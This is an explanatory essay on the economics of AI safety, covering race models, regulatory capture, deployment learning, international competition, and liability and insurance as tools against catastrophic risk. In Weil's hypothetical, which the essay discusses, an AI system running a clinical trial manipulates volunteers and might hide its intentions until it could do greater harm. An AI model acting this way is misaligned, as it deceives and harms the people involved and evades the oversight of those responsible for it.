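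According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms make the race more dangerous. A year earlier, Polborn (2025) found in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that two competitors are the worst case and that each additional one makes the race safer.

In Polborn's model, developers choose how tightly to restrict their AI. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that hits everyone. Only the loosest restrictions in the industry affect the danger. A developer more cautious than its rivals therefore makes its own AI less powerful without making anyone safer, so all developers end up with the same restrictions. How loose those restrictions are depends on the developer that most wants to win.

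The table compares three of the models. For Armstrong and colleagues, it uses the earlier example with full enmity. For Polborn, it assumes that the gain from winning is only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and that a small advantage is usually decisive, so a developer whose AI is 10 percent more powerful is about 17 times as likely to win as its rival.

| Number of developers | Armstrong and colleagues | Gan | Polborn |
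|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 53% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 39% |
| 4 | 75% | 81% | 35% |
| 5 | 80% | 81% | 32% |

The levels depend on each model's inputs, so only the direction of change down each column is meaningful. Polborn's figures fall because a developer with many competitors is less likely to win by loosening its restrictions a little, but would suffer just as much from a catastrophe. An extra developer adds no danger of its own in the model, because the risk of catastrophe depends only on the least careful developer.

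In Gan's model, adding a developer gives each of the others one more rival to take the prize from, and each developer takes a smaller fraction of the hazard into account. Capability research rises from 11 percent of computing power with two developers to 50 percent with three, and reaches its ceiling of 95 percent with four. For these figures, Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds its own hazard, individual developers may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five developers.

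In all three models, a single developer would be safer than two. The models differ on whether a fourth or fifth developer adds to the danger, because that depends on whether risk comes from the least careful developer or from all of them together. Polborn's result also holds only for the safest equilibrium. Another equilibrium always exists in which every developer drops all restrictions, because none could reduce the danger by being careful alone.

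### When rivals can respond to each other

Developers in these models choose only once, whereas a real company that sees a rival speed up can do the same. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that neither firm controls. AI is safe while it stays within what that knowledge can handle, but if the leading firm goes beyond it, a disaster may end both firms' profits.

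What happens depends on how dangerous it is to race:

- If the danger is low, both firms earn more by racing than by keeping to the safe pace, so they race.
- If the danger is high, a firm would slow down for a while even against a rival that never did, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium.
- In between, both racing and restraint are possible. Each firm holds back if it expects that breaking away would start a race, but if it expects its rival to race regardless, it races too.

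Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The middle range of danger, measured as an average rate of disaster, runs from (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, it runs from 0.5 to 1. Its width is (1 − *g*)β, so the range is wider when a rival's progress lowers a firm's profit faster.

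This middle range of danger is the only one where both firms would prefer restraint but may race anyway because they are rivals. When the danger is low, both prefer to race and would do so even if they could sign a binding agreement not to. The race could still be bad for the public, since the firms count only their own profits, but competition would not be the cause.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a lead before its rival reacts. In much of the middle range, restraint lasts only if firms release models soon enough after building them.

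Armstrong and colleagues found that information has the opposite effect. In their example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if the teams can see each other's skill, because a leader with a rival close behind takes less care. The results differ because their teams choose only once, so they can use the information to judge how much care to give up, but not to punish a rival for cutting corners.

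### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition can also make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can each release a new model now, without knowing whether it is safe, or spend one period testing it first. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its rival follows. An unsafe model causes an accident as soon as it is released, and the firm then withdraws it.

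Suppose the whole market for a safe model is worth $1 billion in each of two periods, and an accident costs $10 billion in liability. Firms that release together split the profits and the liability equally. Their models are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. The table applies the formulas of Choi and colleagues to two such cases:

- **Large head start:** the models have a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, testing always detects the problem, and a firm that releases first keeps 70 percent of the market.
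- **Small head start:** the chance is 12 percent, testing detects the problem 80 percent of the time, and the first firm keeps 55 percent.

| Expected profit per firm, $ million | Large head start | Small head start |
|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 450 | 224 |
| Both release now | 400 | 280 |
| Only this firm releases now | 530 | 164 |
| Only the rival releases now | 270 | 396 |

With a large head start, a firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does: 530 instead of 450 if the rival tests, and 400 instead of 270 if it doesn't. Both firms therefore release untested models and earn 400 each, although each would have earned 450 if both had tested. This race to the bottom reduces safety as well as earnings.

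When the head start is small, each firm does better by testing first, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore wait and earn 224 each, although they would have earned 280 each by releasing now. An early release would have shown for certain whether the models were safe, but each firm would rather let its rival take that risk. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

Two features of the market produce these opposite results. A bigger first-mover advantage, the extra profit from releasing before rivals, encourages firms to race. Choi and colleagues expect such an advantage in AI because early users supply data for improving the model, a company can use its best model to help build the next one, and customers find it hard to switch. Less reliable testing can encourage firms to wait, because a firm then learns more from a rival's release than from its own tests.

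In a middle case, the firms may either both wait or both release, depending on what each expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome a race driven by "fear of missing out". They measure all of these distortions against the firms' joint profit, so an early release may be good for the firms but bad for the public, or the reverse.

In the model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one accident with no further damage. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty customer-service tool but not for the catastrophes in Gan's model, because a firm cannot learn from a rival's mistake if that mistake destroys them both. The possibility that competition makes firms too cautious therefore applies mainly to accidents from which the industry can recover.

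### When safety helps a firm compete

In the racing models, taking care reduces a competitor's chance of winning because it uses time or resources that could have gone into the race. Tsoy assumes the reverse for businesses that use AI, such as the travel agencies with chatbots. Accidents cost an agency money through fines or lost reputation, and the more it uses the chatbot, the more accidents it has. A safer chatbot lowers the agency's costs, which lets it sell more and take customers from its rivals.

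An agency gains when it takes customers from a rival, but the industry as a whole does not, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. Suppose five agencies offer services that are moderately close substitutes, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tsoy's formulas imply that a given fall in costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to an agency that achieves it alone as it would be if all five achieved it.

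Adding competitors doesn't always add safety. More competition also reduces profits, so each agency has less business to protect through safety, and its own safety target falls as the number of agencies grows. Tsoy claims that competing firms spend more than they would if they coordinated, not that they spend more than they would with fewer rivals.

The AI model's supplier may still spend too little on safety. The agencies might be willing to pay for more safety together, but each negotiates its own fee.

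Tsoy and Gan can both be right, because they describe different firms and different harms. Tsoy's main model has a single supplier and no catastrophes, so it leaves out the race that Gan studies. Competition could push travel agencies to make their chatbots more reliable while pushing the developers of the underlying models to release those models too soon. Safety gives a firm an advantage when customers or courts punish failures quickly. They might do that for bad advice about a cancelled booking, but not for a first catastrophe.

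## The case that safety regulation is mostly friction

Some people may accept that developers ignore much of the harm they might do and that competition rushes them, yet still oppose safety rules. Opponents point to the benefits the public would lose through delay, the weaknesses of regulators, the lessons that can be learned only through deployment, and the foreign companies that a national rule would not bind.

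### Benefits the developer does not collect

If an AI model helps a doctor catch a cancer early, the patient gains far more than the developer earns from the subscription. The developer has no more financial reason to consider such gains than harm to strangers, so it may release too few models, or release them too late.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated from US profit and productivity data for 1948 to 2001 that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations. Most of the rest went to consumers.

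In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) explain why innovators keep so little of the value they create. The first inventor pays for research that imitators can skip, and early inventions lead to later ones that profit somebody else. They conclude that markets usually reward innovation too little, and that overly strict AI regulation would make this worse.

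So a developer ignores some benefits as well as some harms, and the two omissions can cancel out. Choi and colleagues work out when they do for a developer with no rivals. If its new model is safe, the developer earns a profit and its customers get a consumer surplus, which is the value they receive beyond the price they pay. If the model is unsafe, there is an accident. The developer pays for part of the harm through liability, and outsiders bear the rest. Its decision about whether and when to release is also the best one for society if

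external harm / liability = consumer surplus / profit

When the left side is larger, the developer is too willing to release. When the right side is larger, it is too reluctant.

Suppose the model has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe model would bring $10 million in profit and $20 million in consumer surplus. The table gives two cases, in millions of dollars.

| | Liability 50, external harm 400 | Liability 100, external harm 100 |
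|---|---|---|
| External harm / liability | 8 | 1 |
| Consumer surplus / profit | 2 | 2 |
| Developer's expected gain | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 |
| Society's expected gain | 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 450 = −18 | 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 200 = 7 |

In the first case, the developer releases a model that society would be better off without. In the second, it withholds a model that would benefit society, even though outsiders would bear half the harm from an accident. A rule that made release more expensive would help in the first case, but in the second it would only give the developer another reason not to release the model.

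This complicates the argument for making developers pay for all the harm they do. If the developer in the second case had to pay the full 200, it would expect to lose 11 on a release that is worth 7 to society. It would make the right decision about release if it paid for a third of the harm, because it collects a third of the benefit. If AI developers keep only 2.2 percent of the benefit, as Nordhaus's innovators did, they should pay for only about 2.2 percent of the harm. A developer that paid for 10 percent, like the one in the opening example, would be too reluctant to release.

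However, a liability that gets the release decision right doesn't make the developer careful enough, because the developer pays for all the safety work but shares the benefits with everyone else. Suppose an accident would do 210 of harm and the developer would pay 70 of it. The two ratios now match, and the release is worth 2 to the developer and 6 to society. The developer could spend another 6 on running tests and fixing the faults they reveal, which would halve the chance of an accident to 5 percent. Society's gain would double to 12, but the developer's would fall to zero, so the developer would skip the tests. Benefits to others are therefore a good reason not to block releases, but a much weaker reason to leave safety spending to the developer.

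The condition also assumes that the developer has no rivals. When several developers compete, part of each one's profit comes from customers it takes from the others, and society gains nothing from that part. If a competitor would release a similar model two months later, the first release gives the public only two extra months of benefits. Nordhaus's figure covers innovation across an entire economy over half a century, so it doesn't measure what society loses when one company delays a launch by two months.

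The harm that the worst accidents do to others outweighs even very large spillovers. By Nordhaus's estimate, the public gets about $44 of benefit for every dollar the innovator keeps. The safeguard against human extinction in the earlier example was worth about 3,400 times as much to Americans as to the developer's shareholders. Spillovers may well justify tolerating some everyday chatbot errors, but they are far too small to justify neglecting a catastrophe to that degree.

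Choi and colleagues themselves conclude that direct regulation based on risk, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be warranted. They would first set liability to satisfy their condition, then try to weaken the first-mover advantages that make competitors rush, but they doubt that governments have good tools for the second step.

### What regulators do not know

Like Coase, the economist Harold Demsetz wanted to compare arrangements that could actually exist. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), he criticised what he called the "nirvana" approach, in which colleagues compared actual markets with an ideal and treated every shortfall as a reason for the state to step in. His main target was Kenneth Arrow's argument that private firms invest too little in invention. Demsetz objected that Arrow had not shown that a government would choose its research any better.

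A real AI regulator would have to write rules for a technology that changes while the rules are in draft. Bryan and Teodoridis searched the more than 100 pages of the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act and found no mention of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Early American laws were even narrower. A 2018 California law covered undisclosed bots in sales and elections, and a 2019 Illinois law covered AI that evaluates job interviews. At the time, policymakers worried mostly about discrimination and surveillance.

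A rule can also block the solution to the problem it addresses. Bryan and Teodoridis cite growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to control and understand. If so, a cap on model size would keep out the safer models. Competition might also produce controllable AI without anyone aiming for safety, because coding assistants that follow instructions precisely sell better.

Critics of safety regulation cite nuclear power as a historical warning. In the 1950s, engineers were studying dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules favoured the same designs. Light water reactors came to dominate the industry worldwide, even though experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. The episode shows how officials can stall a technology's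 development by approving only what they already understand, but it doesn't isolate the effect of safety rules, because the government was also subsidising nuclear research and insurance in those years.

According to Choi and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles finds that a standard Pigouvian tax, which charges developers for the harm they cause, fails when regulators can't observe what developers believe about the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues propose one policy for experiments and another for public release.

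Regulators can overcome some of this ignorance. Legislators added duties for developers of general-purpose models before they passed the AI Act in 2024, though by then ChatGPT had been public for more than a year. A government can also require developers to report what they know, which informs the regulator without relying on what it already knows. Bryan and Teodoridis want rules that set goals without prescribing methods and that officials can easily revise. They would restrict developers in advance only where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable.

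That last condition is hard to meet for catastrophic risks, because the accidents people fear most are difficult to specify in advance. A government that waits until it can describe one exactly may not act until after it has happened. When a harm is vague but possibly enormous, officials must either act on poor information or leave the decision to a company that may have somewhat better information but has worse incentives.

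### Whom regulators serve

Even well-informed officials may serve the industry they regulate rather than the public. George Stigler, a Chicago economist and later a Nobel laureate, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually secure their own regulation and that it mainly benefits them. Economists call this regulatory capture. A rule may be worth millions to each of a handful of firms but cost each voter only a few dollars, so the firms lobby for it and the voters don't notice. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not approved a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

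Safety rules can keep out newcomers even if nobody intends it, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for large and small companies. Suppose every new model needs a review that costs $20 million. A developer with $10 billion in sales would spend 0.2 percent of its revenue on the review, while a start-up with $40 million in sales would spend half. The large developer might welcome such a rule, especially if the review covers only tests it already runs. In that case, the rule would add no safety, and customers would pay more because fewer companies would compete for them.

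AI executives ask for rules that suit their own businesses, but they don't agree on which rules. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called on officials at the September 2026 meeting to set up safety tests. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told them not to restrict open-weight models, whose core elements are publicly accessible. He had spent the preceding weeks trying to position Meta as a leader in such models. Elon Musk complained that the European Union's policy "inhibits progress".

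Stigler's account of capture is most convincing when the companies in an industry want the same thing. When large companies disagree, no single rule can please them all, and officials may have more freedom to choose. But capture can also leave an industry with weaker rules than the public would want, or with none, so the risk of capture does not by itself justify leaving the industry unregulated.

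Legislators can limit the harm to newcomers by applying the most expensive duties only to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. A start-up that builds a scheduling tool would then have little to comply with. A newcomer that wanted to build a frontier model would still face the full cost, and the effect of keeping it out on safety is uncertain. If Gan is right that each additional competitor tends to add to the danger, a rule that keeps one out raises prices but makes a catastrophe less likely. In Polborn's model, a third or fourth competitor makes the industry safer, so the same rule would raise prices and reduce safety.

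### What only deployment can teach

Some faults appear only after millions of people have used a model, so a rule that delays its release also delays the discovery of those faults. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), the Toronto economist Joshua Gans examines proposals to hold AI back until people understand its harms. He finds that if people learn about those harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption is generally better, because problems come to light sooner and society can respond to them. The case for faster adoption is stronger still if society can reverse the adoption.

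Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They find that society should adopt a transformative technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. In their model, people learn about the danger over time, and some industries that adopt the technology may be unable to give it up if it turns out to be harmful. Waiting therefore gives people time to learn and leaves fewer industries stuck with a harmful technology.

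The two-period model of Choi and colleagues can show why reversibility matters so much. Suppose a safe AI model would bring society $30 million in benefits in each of two years, and there is a 10 percent chance that the model is unsafe and would do $400 million of harm in each year of use. The developer can release it now or spend the first year on tests, which would catch half of all unsafe models. These are society's expected gains, in millions of dollars:

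| | Developer can withdraw the model | Nobody can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 14 | −26 |
| Test for a year first | 7 | 7 |

Releasing now brings an expected loss of 13 in the first year, since the expected benefit is 27 and the expected harm is 40. After that year, the developer knows whether the model is safe and withdraws it if it isn't, so the second year brings an expected gain of 27 and no harm. The total gain of 14 is twice what society would get from testing first. If nobody can withdraw the model, that knowledge is useless, the second year brings another expected loss of 13, and society would have done much better to test first.

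If tests caught more than about two thirds of unsafe models, testing before release would be better even when the developer can withdraw the model. The argument against delay is therefore stronger when tests are poor, which is also when the public has most reason to worry about a release.

Some harms from AI are much easier to reverse than others. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can switch it off the same day. But a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. Nobody could recall a virus that someone had built with AI's help and released, either.

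Society also learns from harm only if someone notices it and traces it to the AI model. A duty to report serious incidents adds paperwork, but it would let society learn more from each release, so someone who agrees with Gans could support it.

The two positions can be combined by deploying AI first where mistakes do little harm. Bryan and Teodoridis describe a version of this that Acemoglu and Lensman propose for cases where harms are irreversible and correlated across industries, and the government can't set a separate tax for each industry. It would limit AI in high-risk sectors until experience in safer ones suggests that the harms are unlikely. The operator of a nuclear plant, for instance, would wait until AI had proved controllable elsewhere. This approach assumes that AI that behaves safely in an office will probably also behave safely in a nuclear plant.

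Bryan and Teodoridis also credit Joshua Gans with a warning about punishing a harmful technology. Suppose developers can build AI in two ways, and the first turns out to have both large benefits and clear harms. Penalties might push them towards the second, which is untried, could be just as dangerous, and has less certain benefits. Staying with the first may be better, provided that people can survive and correct its harms.

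### Rivals abroad

National rules do not bind companies in other countries. If foreign developers do not change what they do, a rule may make the country lose its lead without making the world safer. This objection is strongest in Polborn's model, where the danger depends only on the least careful developer. If that developer is abroad, a domestic rule burdens companies at home without reducing the danger.

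The US government made this argument repeatedly in 2026. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that in a November CBS interview, President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", but did not want rules to put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He said China had no such restrictions. In September, ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported his view that winning the competition would itself help address the risks.

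On 19 November Trump spoke to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) gives the same sentence with "globalist" in place of "robust". The difference matters because someone who objects only to globalist regulation could still accept strict American rules. An objection to international rules would not have been new, since the White House adviser Michael Kratsios had said in February that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

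These objections are hard to reconcile. If a national rule is useless because China would not follow it, the natural remedy is an agreement that binds China too, yet the administration also rejects global governance. China already regulates AI. Its 2023 Interim Measures require a security assessment for public AI services that could sway opinion, though the measures deal more with political content than with catastrophic risks.

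How much a national rule would weaken a country's lead depends on how far behind its foreign rivals are. If a rule delays each release by two months, the country won't lose its lead to a competitor that is six months behind. The rule might make the domestic race safer if a developer's closest rivals are in the same country and the rule binds them all. Many safety rules have nothing to do with who is ahead. A country can protect its citizens from fake intimate images whatever other countries do, and can apply its rules to any foreign company that sells there.

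The race between countries is harder to dismiss when the prize is military power. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing for a decisive advantage from a new technology. In each period a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states.

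In this model, the state that is behind may be the more reckless one. Suppose it is sure to lose the race if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 20 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 70 percent chance of losing the race. A disaster counts as a loss of 1. If the state thinks losing the race is half as bad as a disaster, its expected loss is 0.5 from waiting and 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45 from deploying, so it deploys. If it thinks losing the race is only 0.3 times as bad, its expected loss is 0.3 from waiting and 0.31 from deploying, so it waits.

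A bigger lead isn't always safer. Stafford and colleagues find that when two competing states are very hostile to each other and the one behind has a real chance of winning by cutting corners, the danger falls if it catches up. When they are less hostile, or the lagging state is too weak to have much chance, the danger rises as the gap closes. Business Standard reports that days before Trump's speech, the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips. Such limits might preserve an American lead and leave time for safety work, but in this model they could also make a capable and hostile rival more likely to cut corners.

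Better safety technology can also backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples with fairly low hostility, both states hold back from deploying the most powerful version if each use has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If research lowers that chance below about 17 percent, both deploy it at every stage, and the overall danger can rise. Larger improvements eventually make the race safer. Reducing hostility never increases the danger in the model.

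Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model of Armstrong and colleagues by adding luck. A state with better technology is more likely to win but no longer certain to. If *k* is a state's performance, its skill minus the care it takes, its chance against a rival is

*e*^(*m* × *k*) / (*e*^(*m* × *k*) + *e*^(*m* × *k*′))

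where *k*′ is the rival's performance, *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. Suppose two states are level and one lowers its care by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to about 52 percent if *m* is 1, to 65 percent if *m* is 6, and to more than 99 percent if *m* is 50. States cut corners when doing so is likely to change the result, so races are usually more dangerous when small leads are decisive. Someone who says that whoever gets to advanced AI first will win everything is describing a very high *m*. That belief makes restraint look foolish, and it also implies that the race is at its most dangerous.

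Whether secrecy makes a race safer also depends on how much luck affects the outcome. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when competitors see each other's skill. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this holds only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Otherwise, the race is safer when states can see each other's skill than when each knows only its own, because states that discover a wide gap compete less.

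Governments have misjudged such gaps before. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in the late 1950s that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. In 1961, it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40.

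The race with China may also be partly a matter of belief. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. They warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears, and might then lose it. The race could also lead to war, for example if one side feared that the other was about to gain the power to destroy its nuclear weapons. Whichever country won, humans might lose control of the AI.

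Two of the three had already argued in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that winning might be worth less than its advocates expect, since a lead in AI may not let a country dominate the rest. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. If those analysts are right, a country that gives up safety for speed takes a lasting risk for a temporary advantage. The argument is weaker if China really is racing and cares less about safety, because then the choice may be between a dangerous American AI and a dangerous Chinese one. Rendall and colleagues still want the United States to work on safety, both alone and with other countries.

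In November 2026 the British government proposed an international agreement to keep AI under human control. This would address the objection about foreign rivals by applying the same rule to them. China's public position is not an obvious obstacle. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping also called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control. Hürriyet Daily News points out that the two powers also share some fears, including attacks on infrastructure and the use of AI to build biological weapons.

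Agreeing that humans should stay in control is much easier than checking that they do. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that its capabilities can only be measured imprecisely. A government that suspects others of cheating undetected has a reason to cheat first. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain between countries, as it does between the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

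## The case for liability, insurance and private agreements instead of rules

Some people who think AI developers spend too little on safety still don't want officials to tell them how to spend more. They would instead make developers pay for a larger share of the harm and let them choose their own precautions. In the opening example, a developer that had to pay more than half the cost of any accident would choose the best level of safety without a regulator. Supporters disagree about who should put pressure on developers. Some rely on courts, others on insurers or licensed private inspectors, and several AI companies want to make agreements with one another.

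### Four tests for choosing between courts and regulators

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Regulation requires precautions before an accident, while liability encourages them through the threat of having to pay afterwards. Shavell argued that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He thought that knowledge and running costs usually favour liability, and that the reason to regulate is that some firms cannot pay or cannot be sued successfully.

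Differences in knowledge favor liability for much of AI. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers see test results and safety problems that outsiders do not. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to use what it knows, whereas a regulator must first obtain the information. Shavell made an exception for risks that take special expertise to understand. Biological weapons may be such a risk, since governments hold secret information about who is trying to build them.

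Running costs also favour liability, though the expense of lawsuits narrows its advantage. Courts cost money only when someone sues, whereas a regulator has to review harmless models too. But in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell estimate that each dollar that reaches an accident victim costs at least another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. In the opening example, full liability would lead the developer to spend 20 on safety, leaving 10 of expected harm. Legal costs of another 10 would bring society's total to 40, still less than the 45 of the unregulated market or the 50 of the rule with 20 of friction.

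A developer has less reason to spend on safety, however, if it may escape a lawsuit. Many harms from AI are diffuse or hard to trace to one company. Suppose the victims of the $1 billion accident have a 40 percent chance of winning in court. The developer then expects to pay $400 million, which is below the $500 million needed to change its decision, so it goes back to spending 5 on safety. A court could correct this by awarding two and a half times the harm when victims win, but the developer would then need $2.5 billion to pay the award.

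### When the developer cannot pay

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Such a firm has no reason to prevent the harm it cannot pay for. The table repeats the opening example, in millions of dollars, except that the law now makes the developer liable for the full 1,000 of harm.

| Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Total cost to a developer that can pay 1,000 | Total cost to a developer that can pay only 400 |
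|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 40 |
| 5 | 4% | 45 | 21 |
| 20 | 1% | 30 | 24 |

The richer developer spends 20, as society would want. The poorer one spends 5, because an accident can cost it no more than the 400 it has. It would still spend 5 if the accident did 100,000 of harm.

The leading AI developers are rich enough to pay for most accidents. A company worth $1 trillion could cover this accident many times over, so the judgment-proof problem would hardly affect it. But if its model helped kill a million people, the harm would be $10 trillion at the usual $10 million per life. The company could pay at most a tenth of that, the same share as the developer in the opening example. The share would be smaller for larger disasters, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue.

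By Shavell's tests, courts are well suited to everyday AI failures, because the victim knows who is responsible, the company can pay, and officials would be slow to learn what went wrong. Courts are weakest against catastrophes and harms spread thinly over millions of people.

### The law that already exists

*Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (Chisholm, October 2026) argues that much of the necessary law is already in place. Fraud, price-fixing and discrimination in lending are illegal whether or not the offender uses AI. Chisholm's main example is a Canadian tribunal's 2024 decision against Air Canada. The airline's chatbot had invented a refund policy, and the tribunal rejected the defence that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

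Chisholm prefers courts partly because thousands of judges learn from real disputes, while a legislature has to guess which harms will matter. Regulators also have lopsided incentives. If a drug kills someone after approval, there are hearings and headlines, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if officials had approved another drug sooner. Chisholm would accept a new rule if lawmakers named the danger and showed that current law doesn't cover it.

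In *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*, a podcast recorded in November 2026, the tort scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that courts can respond sooner than regulators because a court needs no new statute or agency and can act as soon as an injured person sues. Sharkey still sees a role for regulators. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), she takes as her model medical devices, which the United States governs through both federal regulation and lawsuits, and describes a feedback loop in which each informs the other.

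The Air Canada case shows that courts can handle a small, obvious error well, but it is much weaker evidence about whether courts make developers careful. The award was about 800 Canadian dollars, and it was paid by the airline, not a company that builds AI models. Cases against developers are harder, because a victim who sues for negligence must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

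In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this standard makes it too easy for developers to escape liability. When a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a developer that runs all the customary tests will probably avoid liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards might fail. The court is unlikely to ask whether the company should have released the model at all. Weil argues that because AI safety is an unsolved problem, following best practice may not be nearly enough to make a model safe.

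Weil would therefore apply strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts already apply this standard to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Weil expects developers to continue at about the same pace unless their expected liability approaches the benefits, which is when society should want them to slow down. That expectation is too optimistic if developers collect only a small part of the benefits. Under Choi and colleagues' condition, a developer that pays for all the harm but receives only a third of the gain will withhold some models that would benefit society overall.

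### Charging for near misses

Strict liability does nothing about disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Weil would make developers pay earlier, when a smaller accident shows that a much larger one could have happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate these patients, and Weil would add punitive damages for the risk that a similar system might have hidden its intentions until it could do far more harm.

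The size of the extra charge depends on how many such warnings occur for each catastrophe. If *H* is the harm from the catastrophe and *W* is the expected number of warnings for each one, every warning has to cost the developer an extra

*H* / *W*

If *H* is $10 trillion and there are 1,000 warnings, the charge is $10 billion, which a large developer could pay. With only 10 warnings, the charge is $1 trillion, enough to bankrupt almost any company. Weil accepts this limit, and if warnings turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring approval before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs.

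American courts might not allow such awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation. If the patients in Weil's example received $10 million in compensation, a $10 billion punitive award would be a thousand times that amount. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that had not happened. The economists' estimates of this risk vary so widely that two juries could reach very different figures from the same facts.

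Weil points out that even generous damages leave some problems unsolved. They don't reward a developer for safety research that its rivals can use. They also don't cover indirect contributions to the danger. A company that publishes a powerful model might help others catch up and scare the leaders into releasing models carelessly. If one of those releases caused an accident, the victims could not plausibly sue the company that had intensified the race.

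### What insurance adds

An insurer can charge for risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose the law requires the developer with $400 million to insure itself against the full $1 billion of harm. An insurer that can inspect the developer's safety work sets the premium equal to the expected harm: $100 million if the developer spends nothing on safety, $40 million if it spends $5 million, and $10 million if it spends $20 million. Safety spending and the premium together cost the developer $100 million, $45 million and $30 million respectively. It therefore spends $20 million on safety, even though it could not pay for the full harm itself.

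The developer would not buy this policy voluntarily, since going uninsured costs it only $21 million. The inspection also matters, because without it the insurer couldn't tell careful developers from careless ones. If it charged them all $40 million, this developer would save money by spending nothing on safety. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning people take more risks when somebody else pays for the consequences.

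*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers could do a lot to make frontier AI safer, but that the market probably won't bring this about unaided. It suggests requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, but not routine accidents, and encouraging a specialised insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). Under this proposal, a developer could not meet the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary, because the developer would still bear the whole loss.

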